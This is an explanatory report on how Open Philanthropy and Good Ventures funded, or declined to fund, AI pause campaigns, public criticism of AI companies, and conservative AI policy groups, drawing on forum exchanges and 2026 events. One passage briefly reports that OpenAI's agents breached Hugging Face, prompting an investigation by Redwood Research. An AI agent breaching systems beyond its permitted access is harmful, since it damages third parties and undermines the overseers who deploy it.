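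If the first figure were even close to right, the spending would be very good value for anyone who fears extinction, and Good Ventures could afford it, so the dispute is mostly about whether to believe the figure. A commenter asked what forecasting record would justify such confidence. ControlAI can show that its briefings are repeatable and need few staff, since one employee in Canada with no policy experience briefed 89 lawmakers in about half a year. It has much less evidence about what the briefings lead to. A lawmaker risks little by signing a statement, but a country that adopted a ban would give up money and military advantage, and no government has done so.

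The last step in the argument is that the largest funder's absence has done harm. PauseAI needed so little money that Good Ventures would hardly have noticed the expense of keeping it alive. But Moskovitz had said that money was not his scarcest resource, and even a small grant is only worth giving if the group does no harm. A commenter on *Where I Am Donating in 2024*, who ran a different advocacy project, considered PauseAI "likely to be net-negative", especially the US group, because it could not avoid actions that might badly backfire. In 2026 another forum member said donors could not judge PauseAI without a fuller account of its history with PauseAI US. PauseAI's staff promised one later.

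The Survival and Flourishing Fund is sympathetic to pause campaigns but left PauseAI US out of its main round, apparently because it preferred other grants. This makes Open Philanthropy's lack of funding for such campaigns look less like simple prejudice.

### Loud arguments and quiet work

On December 3, 2024, Muehlhauser gave his view of public argument in the same thread as his funding statement, stressing that he was not speaking for Open Philanthropy. He was responding to Yudkowsky's warning that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and to Yudkowsky's suspicion that people in effective altruism softened their language to stay respectable.

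His view was closer to Yudkowsky's than many critics might expect. He wrote that since 2010 he had personally read the arguments as showing that superintelligence built under anything like current conditions would probably kill or severely disempower everyone, though he was less sure after giving weight to other people's opinions. He thought people who held Yudkowsky's view should argue for it "loudly and repeatedly", because the greatest barrier to reducing the risk was a lack of political will.

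But he thought argument could achieve only so much while the evidence was unclear, AI had automated little of the economy and its failures had killed few people. Most concrete progress, in his view, came from dozens of people working for years behind the scenes. His examples were:

- the network of government AI safety institutes, which test advanced models
- the draft code of practice for general-purpose AI under the EU's AI Act
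- companies' responsible scaling policies, which are voluntary promises to add safeguards as models become more dangerous
- American export controls on advanced chips and the machines that make them
- some technical safety research

He added that writings about AI risk had influenced many of the people who did this work. Public argument might be necessary, he said, but it was "far from sufficient".

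Habryka replied that his best guess, though not a confident one, was that these efforts had done more harm than good overall. He thought the export controls were helping to drive an arms race between the US and China. He called the scaling policies largely ineffectual and said they had delayed regulation that did not depend on the companies' supervision. The AI Act seemed very bad to him, but he found it hard to say what difference the safety community's help with drafting it had made. He added President Biden's executive order on AI to the list. It had done "a lot of great stuff", but he feared it had made extinction risk a partisan subject by tying it to more immediate and politicized harms.

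Habryka blamed secrecy for much of this. In his account, people working in private often could not state their real concerns, so they attached their goals to other issues and lost ground when the political climate changed. He agreed that someone had to do the unglamorous work of implementation, but thought it would stay blocked until the public argument was won.

Neither man offered evidence that could settle the matter. Muehlhauser listed existing policies but did not show that they made a catastrophe less likely. Habryka described ways they could have backfired, without showing that the arms race or the partisan split would have been milder otherwise. Muehlhauser's list shows that quiet work can produce rules and institutions, which pause campaigns have yet to do. But if Habryka is right that these policies backfired, more of them would make things worse.

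They also agreed on more than the exchange suggests. Both named political will as the bottleneck, which makes it harder to explain why the largest funder gave so little to groups trying to create it. Habryka objected to hiding one's motives, which is different from working in private. ControlAI, for example, does much of its work in private meetings but opens them by talking about extinction.

ControlAI's approach risks prompting governments to race to own the technology it warns them about. A commenter on its funding appeal argued that warnings about AI had led directly to the founding of OpenAI and Anthropic, and that governments might react the same way. Someone defending the plan replied that entrepreneurs start companies and researchers do research regardless of what they are told, while democracies spread decisions across many people and so tend toward caution. The commenter was unpersuaded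 and expected politicians to seek power. A government can take AI seriously and conclude that it needs to win, and export controls are a mild example of this.

### Whether protest helps

In 2024 Dickens gave to both PauseAI and PauseAI US on a guess that protests work. He then looked for the strongest studies, and in 2025 he was "pretty confident" that peaceful demonstrations have a positive effect. The good evidence concerned nationwide protests. He found no good evidence on small ones, though he suspected that they help too. He found mixed evidence on disruptive protests, such as blockading a company's offices. *Where I Am Donating in 2025* gives the direction of these effects but not their size, so a donor can't use it to estimate how much change to expect for the money.

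Most pause protests have been small. PauseAI described its February 2026 London march, with about 300 people, as the largest AI safety protest to date. The November rally was roughly three times as big but still far short of a nationwide movement. Dickens himself noted that a year of pause protests had produced no big visible effects. He had expected this but still counted it as weak evidence against the protests.

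PauseAI's leaders rely on different research, about how movements grow. One of their main sources is a 1986 study by the sociologist Doug McAdam of Freedom Summer, a dangerous civil rights campaign in the American South. McAdam compared applicants who took part with applicants who withdrew. Both groups believed in the cause, but those who took part were more likely to have friends who were going and experience of organizing. The study supports PauseAI's decision to recruit through local groups, though it has little bearing on whether a movement that recruits well will change government policy.

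Elmore's case rests on the "radical flank effect", in which a bold demand makes other groups' requests seem reasonable. A bold demand could also have the opposite effect if lawmakers come to associate all AI safety proposals with it. Advocates have reported different reactions in Congress. Green-Lowe had found that talk of a ban soon ended a meeting. Felix De Simone, who lobbied for PauseAI US, had met with 16 offices by late 2024 and found them more receptive to warnings about extinction than one might expect, and "occasionally" even to a pause. Both men were describing their own meetings, and neither measured whether staffers became more or less willing to support a moderate bill afterward.

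The research offers some evidence that large, peaceful protests work, but little about the small ones that a funder could have paid for in 2023 or 2024. Winning votes or sympathy in one country is also much easier than securing a treaty that binds rival powers. Given this evidence, a reasonable funder could have either made a modest grant to PauseAI or declined to.

### What changed in 2026

The demand for a halt spread well beyond the safety community in 2026. On October 20, activists held a nationwide protest to "freeze" AI, and KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) covered the rally outside OpenAI's headquarters. Partners on Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* included the Women's March, National Nurses United and the Sunrise Movement, a climate group. Protests on this scale are closer to those examined in Dickens's better studies.

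The mass movement against AI may not be the one that pause campaigners wanted. ControlAI believes that only a specific fear of extinction can hold governments to a ban, and PauseAI's leaders are wary of general anger at AI. They warned that unless they had an organized movement of their own, public concern would find "more diffuse or more hostile outlets". If they are right, funders who left pause groups small reduced the safety community's influence over the mass movement without preventing it.

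Anthropic, a leading AI company, has also moved slightly toward the idea of a pause. PauseAI's leaders quoted it as saying in 2026 that the world would benefit from having the option to slow or temporarily pause development of the most advanced AI. This is much weaker than calling for a pause now, but it makes the idea harder to dismiss as fringe.

Coefficient Giving does not appear to have made a similar statement or given any of the three groups a grant. Moskovitz's money could still reach them through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which has supported PauseAI US before.

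## Public criticism of AI companies

A group can criticize an AI company, for example by saying that OpenAI broke a promise or that Anthropic's safeguards are too weak, without asking anyone to stop building AI. Dickens complained that Open Philanthropy would not support people who stood up to the companies. Muehlhauser replied that its grantees criticized the companies regularly.

### Four degrees of confrontation

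The two men were partly talking about different things, because "criticism" covers acts that carry very different risks:

- Individual criticism: a researcher at a funded group attacks a company in a post under their own name. The employer can call it a personal view.
- Official criticism: the group publishes the attack itself, in a report or press release, and may lose access to the company's models and staff.
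- Support for laws that the companies oppose: this can anger the whole industry, but it singles out no company.
- A sustained campaign or lawsuit against a named company: the aim is to make the company change course or lose something it needs, such as customers or investors.

A funder can welcome posts that criticize AI companies and still refuse to fund a campaign against them. A company targeted by such a campaign will probably ask who funded it, and Moskovitz disliked having to answer for his grantees' actions.

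### The complaint on LessWrong

Dickens began the exchange on LessWrong in the second half of 2024, before the presidential election. A year earlier he had considered Open Philanthropy the gold standard for careful analysis, but he now found it untrustworthy on AI safety and probably still good on other causes. He wrote that it was "reluctant to do anything to stop the companies" that he believed were hastening human extinction, and reluctant to fund anyone who tried. Critics suspected that the funder's ties to Anthropic were a motive. Moskovitz had invested in the company, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, was married to Anthropic's president.

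Dickens called this his "sense" and gave no example of a rejected grant. His complaint was about stopping the companies, which goes well beyond criticizing them in a post.

Habryka agreed with Dickens and thought the problems with Open Philanthropy were broader still, but he partly disagreed about how it treated criticism of AI companies. He warned that he was speculating about "adversarial and somewhat deceptive PR optimization" and was more likely than usual to be wrong, though he was confident of the broad trends.

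Habryka thought the risk to a grantee depended on which company it criticized. Open Philanthropy's relations with OpenAI had collapsed after OpenAI's board briefly fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023, so Open Philanthropy had no goodwill left to protect and did not mind if people criticized OpenAI. Criticizing Anthropic was "slightly risky", especially for a grantee who said that the company was harmful or ought to stop. Mixing praise and criticism would cause no trouble if the grantee avoided a controversial overall verdict. He thought Open Philanthropy had once been much worse about this, and that its concern for its reputation now did more damage in other areas.

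By late 2024, one of Open Philanthropy's harshest critics considered this a fairly minor fault. He guessed that the funder tolerated measured criticism of any company but might have penalized a grantee who campaigned against Anthropic. He did not name a grantee who had been penalized for this.

Akash, another commenter, was more comfortable than Habryka with political caution but was still disappointed. He said he had seen Open Philanthropy "attempt to block or restrain multiple efforts" to explain AI risks plainly to policymakers. He expected Open Philanthropy to answer that the messengers were too inexperienced and might do harm. He agreed that this was a real problem, because people who understood the risks often knew little about policy, and vice versa. He also thought the blocking had become less severe.

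Akash reported what he had seen, so his account is stronger evidence than Dickens's general impression. But he did not identify the efforts. They also concerned warnings to policymakers, and someone can warn Congress about superintelligence without criticizing any particular company.

He also complained that Open Philanthropy had steered many people toward testing models for dangerous abilities and toward the companies' voluntary scaling policies. He attributed this largely to "a bias toward trusting labs" and predicted that within a few years many people would consider it a mistake.

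Part of that prediction has held up. In February 2026 Anthropic revised its scaling policy to remove its unilateral commitments to pause, according to the Center for AI Safety's account in *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026). The title of Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) describes a wider pattern. A company can withdraw a voluntary promise whenever it becomes inconvenient. But these retreats don't prove that the funder was biased, because someone who distrusted the companies might also have worked on voluntary promises while no binding law seemed likely to pass.

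Akash also described pressure that would not appear in grant records. He said people close to Open Philanthropy were expected to check with others before they spoke or acted, and that the culture punished action more readily than inaction. He doubted that the Center for AI Safety would have published its 2023 statement on extinction risk if its director, Dan Hendrycks, had been deeply embedded in that circle.

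The example is awkward for Akash because Open Philanthropy was already funding the center by then. In its report on 2023, Open Philanthropy cited the center when describing how its own early commitment to AI safety had raised awareness of the risks. Akash could reply that he was talking about culture, not money. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic also all signed the statement, so it was not much of an attack on them.

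Another LessWrong thread also included second-hand complaints from a few people who felt that Open Philanthropy had made it harder to argue publicly for AI safety policies because it feared the effect on Anthropic. A commenter there asked for specific examples, which the complaint has lacked throughout.

### Muehlhauser's reply and his list

Muehlhauser answered the general charge in the lukeprog thread in November 2024. He wrote that the leading AI companies were creating "enormous risks to humanity", that their precautions were inadequate, and that specific reckless behavior deserved criticism. He wanted people to celebrate and protect whistleblowers. He said that several grantees regularly criticized the companies in their official communications, as did many senior employees of grantees, but that "this happens too infrequently". He added that groups to which his organization had directed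 money regularly advocated policies that nearly all the leading companies seemed to oppose.

He clearly denied wanting grantees to keep quiet, but he was describing his own view of the companies, so it is less clear that Good Ventures agreed. His reply also partly supports the critics, because if official criticism was too rare, the field's largest funder was in a good position to pay for more of it.

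Dickens asked Muehlhauser for examples of the official criticism and of the policies that companies opposed. On January 3, 2025, Muehlhauser posted 32 links that a colleague had collected and called them a "convenience sample" of criticism by staff and grantees.

| Kind of criticism | Links |
|---|---|
| Posts on X from individuals' accounts | 29 |
| A researcher's forum post about Anthropic's technical work | 1 |
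| An open letter asking AI companies to let employees voice concerns | 1 |
| The Future of Life Institute's 2024 grades for AI companies | 1 |
| A grantee organization's own report or press release | 0 |
| Advocacy for a specific law that companies opposed | 0 |
| A campaign or lawsuit against a named company | 0 |

The count of 29 includes two mistakes. Habryka asked whether the journalist Kelsey Piper was a grantee. Muehlhauser's colleague found that neither Piper nor Sigal Samuel belonged on the list, because both wrote for Future Perfect, a section of the news site Vox that Open Philanthropy had never funded. Muehlhauser thanked Habryka for the correction and offered a similar post by an actual grantee.

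Excluding journalists, the original list has 27 posts from 16 accounts. Six are by Adam Gleave, who runs the research group FAR AI, and six more are by four Open Philanthropy staff members. The staff posts suggest that Open Philanthropy did not want silence about the companies, since it would then have been unlikely to let its own grantmakers attack them in public.

Of the original 29 X posts, 22 went up during two short periods in 2024, according to the timestamps encoded in their addresses. The first ran from mid-May to early June, when OpenAI was in trouble over agreements that stopped departing employees from criticizing it. The second was the week beginning September 25, when news broke that OpenAI planned to end its nonprofit's control of the business. The dates fit Habryka's view that OpenAI had become a safe target, and they suggest that people were reacting to the news more than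 pursuing a plan, though they don't show which company each post was about.

The list disproves the broadest version of the complaint, that people who took Open Philanthropy's money could not criticize AI companies. But Dickens had asked for official communications and opposed policies, and almost every item he got was an individual's post. Because the list is a convenience sample, it can't show that official criticism was absent. Still, Muehlhauser had said such criticism was regular, so a few examples should have been easy to find.

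Open Philanthropy's money may also have made criticism easier in one respect, since a researcher living on a grant is freer to criticize OpenAI than one who works there. The other big employers of safety researchers were the AI companies, and Habryka considered their incentives even worse.

### Grades, a bill and an investigation

Some groups linked to the funder have gone further than posting on X. Their cases are a better test, but only if the funding and the confrontation came at about the same time.

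| Who | What they did | Funding at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Graders for the Future of Life Institute | Graded named companies, 2024 | Several were Open Philanthropy grantees |
| Center for AI Safety | Drafted the first version of SB 1047, introduced in 2024 | Recent grantee |
| Center for AI Safety | Led a statement against Anthropic, November 2026 | Apparently none since 2024 or earlier |
| Redwood Research | Investigated OpenAI's agents at OpenAI's request, 2026 | Current grantee |
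| Public Citizen | Joined a lawsuit against five AI developers, November 2026 | No known grant for AI work |

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a later edition, gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. Its reviewers also objected that companies including Anthropic and OpenAI, which had once banned military uses of their models, were now seeking defense partnerships. Mistral told Axios that the grading method penalized companies that release their models openly.

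But the Future of Life Institute published the grades, and the graders only contributed their judgment. Muehlhauser's example shows that grantees could take part in another organization's official criticism, which is different from Open Philanthropy paying for it. His example also concerns the 2024 panel, so it does not show who was funding the reviewers in 2026.

SB 1047 is a stronger example in Open Philanthropy's favor. The Center for AI Safety, a recent grantee, helped write the bill, which much of the industry fought. Open Philanthropy made its main grants to the center in 2022 and 2023, and legislators introduced the bill in February 2024. Muehlhauser could have cited this in answer to Dickens's second request.

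Open Philanthropy had stopped funding the center by the end of that year. There seems to be no evidence that it did so because of the bill, and the center did not fall into any of Todd's categories of excluded work.

Redwood Research is the clearest example of a currently funded group examining a company's failures. According to Stan, OpenAI brought in Redwood to investigate after OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The investigation was real scrutiny but not very confrontational, because OpenAI had asked for it.

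### The statement against Anthropic

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, its most confrontational act. The signatories called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and urged people to reject the company's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of the greater good." Open Philanthropy's funding of the center had ended about two years earlier.

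According to Constantin, the center charged that Anthropic warned about AI systems that improve themselves while presenting its work on them to investors as an advantage, that it had weakened its scaling policy, and that it had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* that the statement had more than 1,000 signatures within a week. The share sale still raised a record sum of more than $81 billion.

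The statement named a single company and appeared just as that company was asking the public for money, though one statement is not a sustained campaign. It doesn't show that Coefficient Giving tolerates such work, because Coefficient Giving does not appear to have been funding it. It also doesn't show that the center had to lose its funding before it could speak out, since the center had already fought the industry over SB 1047.

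The statement's site lists about 90 people. Many of those from AI safety groups lead organizations that are not among Coefficient Giving's usual grantees, including PauseAI, PauseAI US, ControlAI, MIRI and the Future of Life Institute. Nobody on the list gave an affiliation with Redwood, MATS or GovAI, all of which have received large grants from Coefficient Giving.

Dickens and Akash would have predicted that pattern, but it has other possible explanations. Staff at the funded groups may think Anthropic is safer than its rivals, or need its cooperation for their research. They may also hope for grants from Anthropic's co-founders, who have promised to give away most of their equity. That would be a reason to stay quiet even if Coefficient Giving encouraged them to speak. Or the organizers may not have asked them.

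Exceptions include Stephen Casper, a researcher whose criticism of Anthropic's technical work was on Muehlhauser's list, and Mark Nitzberg, executive director of the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, which Open Philanthropy helped to launch in 2016. Both signed the statement. Past support had not kept them from signing, though it is unclear whether either was receiving money from Coefficient Giving in 2026.

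### Watchdogs and auditors

Watchdog groups mainly exist to confront companies. In August 2026, Public Citizen, an American consumer group, accused AI companies of hypocrisy for warning about AI-enabled cyberattacks after blocking regulation, according to Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* (2026). In November, it and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal. The Midas Project, a much smaller watchdog, focuses on AI companies. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, signed the statement against Anthropic.

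There seems to be no public record that Coefficient Giving funded either group's work on AI or that either group asked it to. Public Citizen has its own donors and took up AI as one issue among many, so its absence from the grant lists means little. A watchdog may also choose to go without a grant to stay independent of the funder. Habryka said that METR and the Alignment Research Center, two research groups, had mostly avoided Open Philanthropy's money to limit conflicts of interest.

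Coefficient Giving has lately shown more interest in independent scrutiny. Its *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found new AI safety organizations, compares AI with aviation, which has incident investigators, and finance, which has independent auditors. It says AI had nothing similar until recently.

Investigators and auditors can badly damage a company if they find something wrong. But people trust their findings partly because they did not start out as the company's opponents, and they often depend on the company for access. Redwood's investigation of OpenAI fits this description well. A group that wanted investors to shun Anthropic would not, and there is still no public example of Open Philanthropy or Coefficient Giving knowingly funding such a campaign.

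## Policy groups on the political right

Open Philanthropy's staff publicly conceded part of the complaint about conservative groups, but much less than the critics had alleged. They never said exactly which groups Good Ventures would not fund.

### From "even slightly right of center" to "some kinds"

Habryka made the broadest version of the claim in a 2024 LessWrong exchange, where he wrote that, as far as he could piece together, Open Philanthropy did not want to fund any policy work that was "even slightly right of center". He thought this was because Moskovitz was very active in the Democratic Party and did not want to be associated with anything that looked right-wing. When a reader asked for examples, Habryka mentioned the $24 million he said Moskovitz had given to support Joe Biden in 2020. But he knew of no public example of a right-leaning project that could not get funding, and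 he was reluctant to disclose private ones.

That November, a commenter reposted the claim in a reply to Tremlett's *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures funding shift?* (2024). Zachary Robinson, who ran the Centre for Effective Altruism, answered, "This is false." He gave no evidence, and Habryka objected that this left nothing to discuss. Habryka said that several people at or close to Open Philanthropy had agreed it was very hesitant about such groups. He suggested Robinson could instead have written that there was a large left-leaning bias but Open Philanthropy would often overcome it for a good enough project, which is far easier to defend than Habryka's original claim.

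A week later, in lukeprog's thread, Muehlhauser wrote that almost all the American policy work his organization funded was nonpartisan or bipartisan. But he said that most people in AI policy, and most of their contacts, were personally left of center. He therefore considered work that reached conservatives "especially urgent and neglected", and said his team regularly recommended right-of-center projects "to several funders".

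A commenter named Jason noticed that this sentence did not mention Good Ventures. He thought such a carefully written post would have named the foundation if Open Philanthropy could recommend these projects to it. Five days later Muehlhauser confirmed that Good Ventures did not consider itself the right funder for "some kinds" of right-of-center AI policy advocacy. He added that the boundaries were fuzzy, might shift, and were "pretty far from" what Habryka had alleged. Another commenter, David Mathers, asked which kinds he meant, but Muehlhauser did not answer him in the thread.

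Habryka was confident that most readers had taken the first statement to mean that Good Ventures had no particular objection to conservative groups. Muehlhauser's words were accurate, since "several funders" need not include Good Ventures. But a reader who knew that Good Ventures paid for most of the grants would have assumed it was one of those funders.

Habryka's explanation for the refusals also remains unconfirmed. Mathers was much more troubled by a donor who doesn't mind a group's ideas but fears losing influence with Democrats than by one who thinks the ideas are bad. Another forum member thought the real objection was to people with racist views around the rationality community and had little to do with conservatives in general. Moskovitz did name political influence among his scarce resources, which fits the fear of losing influence, but he does not seem to have publicly connected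 this to conservative policy groups.

### Three ways to reach conservatives

People in this debate often count different things as right-of-center work. A conservative organization has staff who share Republicans' values and can speak to them as allies. A bipartisan organization briefs both parties without being affiliated with either. A liberal organization might run a conservative project, such as hiring someone to write about AI for conservative magazines, while its leaders and donors remain on the left. All three "engage with the right", but a funder could support bipartisan and liberal groups for years without supporting a conservative one.

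The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a Republican-leaning technology think tank, is the clearest example of a conservative grantee. Open Philanthropy's *Foundation for American Innovation AI Safety Policy Advocacy* records a June 2023 grant of $552,500 for policy research and advocacy on AI safety. Good Ventures lists the same grant on its site, so it was evidently the donor. The later exit grant of $423,500 brought FAI's total to $976,000.

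These grants disprove Habryka's claim as he worded it, because Good Ventures had paid a conservative group to advocate on AI. But the exit grant supports a milder version of the claim. Open Philanthropy's description of that grant mentions no problem with FAI's work, and Todd gave FAI as his example of the Republican-leaning think tanks that Good Ventures had stopped funding. The staff could still have been disappointed with the first grant's results, since funders rarely publish such judgments.

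Horizon pays for fellows with technical knowledge to work in government and places them in both Republican and Democratic congressional offices. Muehlhauser cited it as proof that Good Ventures directly funded a lot of work with the right, and he expected such grantees to do more of this work once Republicans controlled the White House and both houses of Congress.

Habryka accepted that Open Philanthropy funded bipartisan groups, but he thought their position was precarious. He believed Horizon's funding might be in danger if a former fellow became a prominent Republican and publicly credited the program, but not if the fellow became a prominent Democrat. This was a prediction, and he did not name a bipartisan group that had lost funding this way. He also thought that looking professional and making few public statements helped Horizon.

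Akash, the LessWrong commenter who had described pressure on people close to Open Philanthropy, doubted that all groups called "bipartisan" were bipartisan. He suggested asking what percentage of a group's staff were Republicans. This test separates groups that know Republicans from those that only send them reports, but he admitted that it was only a rule of thumb, because some groups staffed mostly by Democrats work well with both parties.

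Max Nadeau, who worked at Open Philanthropy, offered Civita, a Norwegian think tank, as a counterexample to Habryka's claim. Open Philanthropy had described Civita's work with conservative lawmakers as a way to build right-of-center support for foreign aid. Habryka replied that he had obviously meant American politics, and that "right of center" means something very different in Norway. Civita was an exception to the literal claim about "any policy work", but a grant for Norwegian aid policy is almost no evidence of whether Good Ventures would fund Republicans on AI.

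There seems to be no well-documented AI grant to a liberal group for a conservative project. A Democratic donor could easily make such a grant, but it would be the kind least convincing to Republicans, who could see that a liberal group was in charge.

### The public grant record

Open Philanthropy had funded American groups on the right before 2024, mostly on subjects other than AI. One forum member pointed to its support for the Nolan Center for Justice, part of the American Conservative Union, which runs the CPAC conference and is closely identified with the Republican Party. The grant was for criminal justice reform, which had backers in both parties, and most of the other groups in that program appeared to lean left.

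| Group | Subject | Date | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Niskanen Center, centrist with libertarian roots | Immigration | Before the 2024 dispute | Three grants |
| Nolan Center for Justice | Criminal justice | 2021 | Unclear |
| Foundation for American Innovation | AI safety policy | June 2023 | $552,500 |
| Foundation for American Innovation | AI safety policy | After June 2023 | $423,500, as an exit grant |
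| Civita (Norway) | Foreign aid | 2025 | $240,000 |

Habryka gave o1-preview, an OpenAI model, a spreadsheet of the 2024 grants and asked whether any had gone to a right-of-center political organization in the United States. The model found none. Jeff Kaufman, another forum member, suspected this only meant that the grants did not look political, and suggested asking the same question about the left.

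The model then listed 11 of 151 grants, or about 7 percent, as left-of-center policy work. They totaled about $6.4 million out of $162 million, or 4 percent. But the list included two groups that campaign for more housing, a trade association for plant-based food and a Harvard clinic on animal law. A forum member who went through it did not think housing was a particularly left-wing cause, and said the argument was not about animal welfare or global health. Habryka was not impressed with the answer either.

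The exercise suggests that Open Philanthropy's public grants in 2024 included no obvious American conservative group. It doesn't support the idea that Open Philanthropy's AI grants went to the left, because none of the 11 grants was for AI. Most of the AI grants went to groups with no clear political side. Habryka acknowledged that less than a year had passed since Good Ventures changed its approach, so a lack of conservative grantees in that period was weak evidence.

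Other large foundations with liberal reputations have supported conservative and free-market think tanks. According to the foundations' grant records, the Hewlett Foundation awarded the R Street Institute $1.25 million in general support over two years in March 2024, and the Ford Foundation approved $1 million in general support for the American Enterprise Institute in May 2025. General support is a strong sign of tolerance because the grantee decides how to spend it.

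FAI received $1.7 million in 2025, according to the Packard Foundation's *The Foundation for American Innovation*, well over its two Open Philanthropy grants combined. A donor on the left can clearly work with such groups. But the comparison is imperfect, because Ford, Hewlett and Packard spread responsibility across boards and professional staff, while critics hold Moskovitz personally responsible for what Good Ventures funds.

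Packard's grant funded a project on reforming the federal government, so it did not replace the AI safety funding FAI had lost. Jaan Tallinn may have replaced some of it. Longterm Wiki, which compiles grant records, lists $189,000 for FAI from the Survival and Flourishing Fund in July 2023 and another grant in 2025, with Tallinn as the source. Todd wrote in his funding guide that an AI fellowship at FAI, run by Sam Hammond, could use more money. He also warned that the program was new and that extra fellows would probably bring diminishing returns.

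Grants made since October 2025, when Good Ventures said it would consider more right-of-center AI policy work, are much harder to trace. A page of 25 grants from Open Philanthropy's database, saved that November, includes only one to an avowedly right-of-center group, Civita, but few grants approved after the announcement would have appeared so soon. Coefficient Giving then replaced the database with a selection of grants, and the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* notes that some of Coefficient Giving's grants are not public.

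No grant to an American conservative group for AI policy seems to have become public since the change. Coefficient Giving may have made such grants privately or referred these groups to other donors. A conservative group might well prefer privacy if it expected Republicans to hold Moskovitz's funding against it.

### Too little money, or too few applicants?

Muehlhauser did not think Good Ventures' position should much affect anyone's plans. He said donors had "millions (maybe tens of millions)" of dollars available for right-of-center work on catastrophic AI risks. His team had searched for years and found only a few projects that met its standards. He said anyone who wanted to start or expand a group doing this work should do so and apply.

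Habryka did not believe that money was plentiful. Donors other than Good Ventures rejected most of what Open Philanthropy sent them, so he reasoned that losing Good Ventures must mean much less funding. He also thought Muehlhauser rarely met the people who could do good work on the right, partly because of earlier choices by Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. He knew of one or two right-of-center projects that had eventually found money, and he felt Open Philanthropy had been slightly unhelpful to them.

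Muehlhauser guessed that in those cases his team had not been impressed by the project. He said that being right-of-center counted in a proposal's favor. That would mean conservative groups faced a lower bar for a recommendation, even if Good Ventures then declined to fund them.

It is possible for donors to reject most recommendations while most recommended groups still find money. Suppose Muehlhauser's team sends a proposal to five donors and each has a 70 percent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all five refuse is:

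0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.17

The group would then have an 83 percent chance of getting at least one grant. But if all five donors accept and reject the same kinds of proposals, its chance could be as low as 30 percent. Donors who know one another and share a dislike of conservative politics might be closer to the second case. A small grant from one of them might fall well short of what Good Ventures could have paid.

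Todd estimated that the groups Good Ventures avoided had to meet a higher bar to get funding elsewhere, which partly supports Habryka. If money for conservative groups had been plentiful, their bar should not have been higher. But Todd's estimate covered all the excluded categories together, so it could mostly reflect groups like Lightcone. He also saw only one funder's round, while Muehlhauser was talking about several donors.

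Muehlhauser said that few good applicants existed in 2024, and Habryka was explaining why. If people expect the largest funder to reject conservative groups, they will start fewer of them, and the funder's staff will then honestly report a shortage of applicants. A grantmaker can't discover this effect from the proposals it receives.

But the shortage could have had other causes. Muehlhauser had said that the people in AI policy mostly leaned left, referring to the whole field and not only his organization's grantees. There would be few conservative founders in such a field even if every donor welcomed them. Conservatives who are skeptical of regulation may also be less interested in work that often involves advocating for it.

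A few kinds of evidence would help to separate these explanations:

- Funders could publish how many right-of-center proposals they received, how staff rated them and how many found money elsewhere. Good proposals that went unfunded would show that money was short.
- Researchers could interview conservatives who considered starting an AI safety group and decided against it. Habryka's account predicts that many would mention Good Ventures.
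- Funders could compare applications before and after October 2025. A clear rise would suggest that the earlier policy had kept people away.

The effect of the October 2025 change is hard to isolate because other things changed too. In July 2026 Caleb Watney began to take over American AI policy grants from Muehlhauser. According to Coefficient Giving, Watney had worked at the R Street Institute, studied and held a fellowship at the free-market Mercatus Center, and worked at the Progressive Policy Institute, which is close to moderate Democrats. He probably knows conservatives whom Muehlhauser's team did not. If applications rise under Watney, it may be because he is better at finding people, which would partly support Habryka's point about who Open Philanthropy was meeting.

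A large funder can also try to fix a shortage of applicants. In his letter on 2025, Berger wrote that for many of the organization's best grants, staff first had to recruit a founder or effectively incubate a group. He also recalled making small grants to campaigns for more housing when almost nobody was organizing on the subject. These grants made Open Philanthropy the movement's biggest funder, and the movement later won major changes in New York and California.

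Muehlhauser said that his team had looked for right-of-center projects, but it is not clear whether the team tried to create any. Starting a group would have been risky if Good Ventures might refuse to fund its growth. The foundation's reluctance could therefore have reduced the number of applicants even if, as Muehlhauser said, every good applicant found a donor.

### Did the refusals make AI safety partisan?

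Habryka thought the refusals did more damage than the loss of a few grants. In his view, they encouraged polarization "with billions of dollars" behind them. His argument needs four things to be true:

1. Good Ventures turned away conservative groups because of their politics.
2. Other groups avoided the right to protect their funding, and some conservatives never started groups at all.
3. Republicans therefore heard about AI risk mainly from people on the other side.
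4. This made them more hostile to AI safety than they would otherwise have been.

Muehlhauser confirmed much of the first point, though he did not give the foundation's reasons or define the boundary. The evidence for the second is mixed. Habryka described a strong incentive to avoid the right, since a group that moved toward it might lose all its Good Ventures funding, and a vague boundary would make cautious groups stay further away than necessary. But Horizon kept working with Republican offices and kept its funding. Nobody has publicly identified a group that dropped its work with Republicans for this reason.

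The third point fits Muehlhauser's own description of a field whose people and contacts were mostly on the left. By refusing to fund some conservative groups, Good Ventures gave up a way to reduce that imbalance, though the refusals did not create it. An FAI report could reach Republicans who would ignore the same argument from a university center in California. It is unclear how much difference a few more such reports would have made.

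The fourth point is the hardest to establish, although events in 2026 made it look more plausible. Several Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name. In mid-September the Department of War posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", and Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, called its ideology "dangerous".

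The best evidence for Habryka's argument is that the movement's politics made it easy to attack. A 2024 survey found that 70 percent of its members leaned left, and critics on social media circulated some members' views on open borders and gender. If more well-known conservatives had been warning about AI, officials would have found it harder to dismiss the warnings as a left-wing project.

Forlini also reported reasons for the attacks that had little to do with who received grants. The administration feared losing ground to China, worried that slower AI development would hurt the stock market, and wanted to discredit fears about AI before they led to legislation. A government with those aims would probably have opposed AI safety groups even if Good Ventures had funded every conservative think tank that asked, though it might have criticized the safety groups in different terms.

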